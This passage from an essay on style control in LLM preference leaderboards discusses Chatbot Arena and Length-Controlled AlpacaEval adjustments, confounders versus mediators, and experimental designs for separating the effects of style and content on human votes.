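The Claude models rose, and the two small models fell a long way. The post also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed at 6, and its rank on hard prompts rose from 4 to 3. Ranks exaggerate some of these changes because five models shared sixth place before the adjustment, so a small change in score could move any of them several places.

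LMSYS calls the style features confounders, though it grants that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Researchers can choose which variables to hold fixed, but whether a variable is a confounder depends on what causes what. On Arena, the model determines the length of the answer, so style is a mediator, just as it is in a before-and-after comparison. LMSYS hoped that the adjusted scores would better reflect each model's "intrinsic ability", which is closer to the effect with style held fixed than to the total effect.

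### An earlier adjustment for length

LMSYS's approach followed *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). In AlpacaEval, a version of GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also a GPT-4 Turbo. Developers could raise their models' scores a lot by making answers longer. The baseline model beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

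Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. In the length term, an extra 500 words matter less when one answer is already much longer than the other. They then set this term to zero and recalculated the win rates. The baseline won 51.6% of the time when told to give detail and 41.9% when told to be concise.

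Dubois and colleagues call length a mediator and say their method was inspired by ways of estimating a "controlled direct effect", meaning an effect with a mediator held fixed. They asked what the win rate would be if both models' outputs had the same length. They also use the word "confounders" in their abstract, but in their diagram and their question they treat length as something the model produces.

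The models that fell furthest in the rankings were open models trained with RLHF. One model trained with DPO wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The win rate of a GPT-4 version with short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

After the adjustment, the correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). Those Arena rankings predate LMSYS's style control, so they still included voters' own preference for long answers. The better agreement therefore suggests that the automated judge rewarded length more than people did. It doesn't show that people were wrong to reward length at all, so it isn't a reason to remove the effect of length from human votes too.

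In *Aligning Model Evaluations with Human Preferences*, Daynauth and Mars (2024) treat raters' preference for longer answers as both a bias and a standard. They call it a bias because models won more often when their answers were longer, but this is only a correlation, and the longer answers may have been better. They then adjust a GPT-4 judge to agree more closely with the same raters. Their correction factor also includes the human win rate, so some improvement in agreement is almost automatic.

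### How Arena uses style control in 2026

Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that collected its own votes on models. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can see how much the adjustment changes a given model's ranking.

Arena doesn't apply the same style adjustment everywhere. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena made ordinary Bradley-Terry scores the default for search, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. Citations and long summaries of web pages may be what people want from a search answer.

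Estimates of the effect's size also vary within ordinary chat. *RSI Arena* estimates a length coefficient of 0.169 from one stage of its votes and 0.394 from another, compared with the 0.249 that LMSYS published in 2024. *RSI Arena*'s two estimates have wide, overlapping intervals, so chance could explain the gap. But a developer who uses a public leaderboard's coefficient to correct a small study could easily remove half or twice as much of the length effect as they should.

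Arena's regression also includes a term closely related to the source of an answer. In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats with a single model into anonymous comparisons. Voters favored models from the same organization as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat, and in May Arena added an indicator for this to the regression. Voters may have recognized a familiar style and trusted it, or they may have liked an answer that continued smoothly from what came before, without thinking about who wrote it. The indicator removes the advantage without distinguishing between these explanations.

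### What the regressions miss

Arena's four features leave out most of the signatures a reader might notice, such as stock openings, overused words, praise for the question and offers of further help. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but no list will be complete. The effect of any style the regression doesn't measure ends up in the model's strength score or in the coefficient of a measured feature. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The coefficients for the four features may likewise include the effects of things the regression doesn't measure.

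Stylistic features such as length may also stand in for quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes the answer both longer and better. The regression would then attribute some of the explanation's benefit to length. Scale AI's voters chose an answer 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter, but these figures don't distinguish useful detail from padding.

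*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) illustrates this problem with data from Compar:IA, a French site similar to Arena. The change in a model's rating after style control correlated with its average amount of formatting at −0.98, so the models that used the most formatting lost the most. This confirms that the adjustment worked as designed, but it can't show whether the adjustment removed bias or useful evidence of quality, because the original and adjusted ratings come from the same votes.

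Holding length fixed can bias the comparison of content. Suppose the reference model usually writes 150 words and the trained model usually writes 300. When both write 220, the reference model's answer may contain more relevant content than usual and the trained model's answer less, which would favor the reference model. Because the amount of relevant content affects both length and the rating, adjusting for length without measuring content creates a new bias.

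The problem is worse with only two versions. If one version's answer is longer in nearly every pair, there are few pairs of equal length, and the regression has to extrapolate from little data. Dubois and colleagues showed how large the error can be by cutting GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. A safeguard that kept the length coefficient small reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

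Length-controlled win rates still change with response length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a small Llama model to obey length limits, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as the limit varied.

None of these regressions has a term for voters' beliefs about which model wrote an answer. If voters recognize a model by its headings, some of the bias from that belief goes into the coefficient for headings, and style control removes that part. If they recognize it by its openings or vocabulary, the bias stays in the model's strength score. Arena discards chats in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity (less than 4% of votes), but this filter can't catch voters who recognize a model from an ordinary answer.

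Scale AI included loading time in its regression and found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. It suspects that users believed the wait meant the model was thinking harder. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. But models that take longer may also give better answers, and Scale AI acknowledges that factors it did not measure could explain the preference.

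### Should style count?

The argument for counting style as part of the effect is that style can make an answer more useful. Someone who asks how to take three medicines needs to find the right dose at the right time of day, which is easier in a table than in a paragraph. A well-placed hedge helps the reader judge how far to trust a claim. People pay editors to make such improvements. Users also always receive the content and style together, so a score that removes style doesn't describe the product they use. On this view, a developer who trains a model to explain things clearly and then removes the effect of clarity from the score leaves out part of the improvement that training produced.

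The opposing case starts with Goedecke's argument, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, that people can no longer easily judge the content of strong models' answers. He asked two models about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India and got two long, detailed answers that mostly agreed but stressed different points, and he couldn't tell which was better. A voter in that position falls back on length, friendliness and emojis. Someone using a model to fix a bug has a better test, which is whether the code works.

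Goedecke's main example is Llama 4. Meta entered a version tuned for chat, which wrote very long answers full of emojis and ranked second on the leaderboard. The version Meta released ranked 32nd. This is nearly a before-and-after comparison, and it shows how much a developer can gain by training for votes, but not that style alone made the difference, because the two versions may also have differed in content. Goedecke bases his claim that people prefer plainer models for real work on his impression of what users say.

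The argument for removing style becomes stronger once developers train on the votes. Making every answer longer and warmer is much easier than making it more accurate, and preference training can turn voters' slight preference for a style into something the model does constantly. Voters would then be unable to judge quality from a feature that was once a fair sign of effort.

Whether style is a confounder or part of the effect depends on the feature. A developer can test whether a feature, such as a table of doses, helps readers by having them use the answer. Depending on the question, readers could choose a dose, fix a program or say how certain the evidence is, and the developer would record how often they were right and how long they took. If a feature that raises the win rate also helps readers do the task, it belongs in the result. If it leaves them no better informed, there is good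 reason to exclude it, at least when the developer wants to know whether the model has become more useful.

A hedge is part of the claim it qualifies, so a regression that counts hedges as style and holds them fixed would remove a difference in accuracy. The same applies to a refusal, a warning or a statement that the model doesn't know the answer.

### Varying style and content separately

An experiment can vary style and content independently, which no regression on ordinary votes can do. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown. No published experiment yet appears to have varied style and content independently with a preference-trained model and its reference model, though several studies have done part of this.

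Zhang and colleagues used pairs of answers that differed only in bold type or lists, but only automated judges rated them. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) controlled for length by choosing, from a larger collection of fact-checking articles, pairs in which the human and machine versions were similarly long. Their average lengths differed by about 5%, and each participant saw five pairs. Matching avoids the guesswork of a regression, but it leaves all other differences in style, and the matched articles may be unusual.

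*Mind the Style Gap* (2025) comes closer to separating the two. For each original sentence, it includes one rewrite that changes the style a lot but keeps the meaning, and another that changes the style less but contains a deliberate error. The researchers built these sentences to test automatic measures of rewriting, so people rated style and meaning rather than choosing the sentence they preferred. A preference between the two rewrites would also be hard to interpret, because they differ in both style and meaning.

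Another approach is to leave the texts unchanged and ask about content and style separately. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), raters chose which of two texts better covered the requested content, then which better matched a sample of someone's writing style. They agreed more about content than about style. Separate questions are easy to add, but a rater who enjoys reading an answer may give it too much credit for its content.

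The full experiment needs four answers to each prompt. A developer would write each version's content in both versions' styles, then have raters compare every answer with the reference model's original. Here is an invented result, in log-odds with the win rate in brackets.

| | Reference style | Trained style |
|---|---|---|
| Reference content | 0 (50%) | +0.5 (62%) |
| Trained content | +0.4 (60%) | +1.0 (73%) |

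If raters have no beliefs about the source, the total effect is 1.0. Alone, the trained content adds 0.4 and the trained style adds 0.5. The remaining 0.1 is an interaction that appears only when the two occur together. This could happen if, for example, the trained version covers more points and headings are more useful when there are more points to organize.

The interaction comes from content and style together, so the same four numbers fit a developer's decision to credit it to either one. Content accounts for half of the total effect if the developer credits the interaction to content, and 40% if the developer credits it to style.

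The style-fixed effect therefore depends on which style the developer holds fixed. The trained content is worth 0.4 in the reference style and 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the trained style. Arena's regression would give a single figure, because it has no term that lets the value of content depend on style.

Whether content and style interact can also depend on the scale. Suppose each adds 2.0 in log-odds, with no interaction on that scale. Either one alone raises the win rate from 50% to 88%, a gain of 38 points. Together they raise it to 98%, a gain of 48 points rather than the 76 we would get by adding the separate gains, because a win rate can't exceed 100%.

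To distinguish an interaction as small as 0.1 from zero in this example, the developer would need about 5,200 independent ratings of each of the three altered answers. With 500 ratings each, the estimate for content alone would be 0.4, give or take 0.18, which may be precise enough for most purposes. The two mixed answers also require rewriting, which can change their content.

The experiment can't isolate the belief bias, because raters may recognize the trained style wherever it appears. Suppose recognition adds 0.2 to the scores of both answers in that style. The table would then show 0.7 and 1.2 in the right-hand column, and the trained version's win rate would be 77%. The developer would conclude that style by itself added 0.7, although it would add only 0.5 for readers with no idea of the source. Randomly assigned labels could separate the effect of style from the effect of belief about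 the source.

### Side effects in drug trials

Drug trials have a similar problem with side effects. Some antidepressants cause a dry mouth. A patient who notices it may work out that they got the drug, expect to feel better and report less depression. The treatment causes the dry mouth, as training causes the style, and the dry mouth affects the reported outcome by changing what the patient believes.

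Removing the style from an answer may remove some of the benefit that researchers want to measure, because the style is part of the answer that the rater is judging. In this respect, style is more like the drowsiness caused by a sedating antidepressant than like dry mouth. Dry mouth may reveal the drug, but it does nothing for depression, so removing its influence on patients' reports would remove none of the benefit. Drowsiness may also reveal the drug, but it may help patients sleep, and questionnaires about depression often ask about sleep.

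Side effects can reveal which patients in an antidepressant trial received the drug, so some researchers give the control group an active placebo, a substance that causes a dry mouth without treating depression. Both groups then have the same clue, and the comparison still measures the drug's effect. The equivalent for a language model would be to rewrite the reference model's answers in the trained style. But if that style helps readers, the control group has received part of the treatment, and the comparison no longer measures the full effect of training.

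### Which quantity to use

Suppose the trained version has slightly worse content (−0.2) but a style that raters prefer (+0.5), with no interaction or belief bias. The total effect is +0.3, so the trained version wins 57% of comparisons, but it wins only 45% when style is held fixed.

If the developer is deciding which version to offer for everyday chat, the total effect matters most, because users will get the whole answer, including its style. It predicts which version they would choose, though the developer should still check that the better-liked answers aren't less accurate. For medical advice, the developer should give the 45% more weight than the 57%, and direct tests of accuracy would be better evidence than either.

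The style-fixed effect is more useful for deciding how to train next. Here it suggests that training on the preference data improved the presentation but made the content somewhat worse. The developer might keep the reference model and prompt it for a clearer layout, or change the data and train again. A claim that training made the model better informed or better at reasoning should also rest on the style-fixed effect, because a 57% win rate that comes entirely from style would not support that claim.

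If the belief bias could account for most of the trained version's lead, the developer needs a better blind before using the win rate for anything. A company forecasting customer satisfaction has some reason to keep the effect of belief in its measurements, because customers will see the model's name. But it should measure that effect with the real name shown and over a long period of use, since Morabito and colleagues' participants revised their opinions after only three tasks.

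A developer should choose which quantity to report before collecting ratings. In this example, a developer who chooses after seeing the results can report either that the new version won or that it lost, and defend either choice as the right way to treat style.
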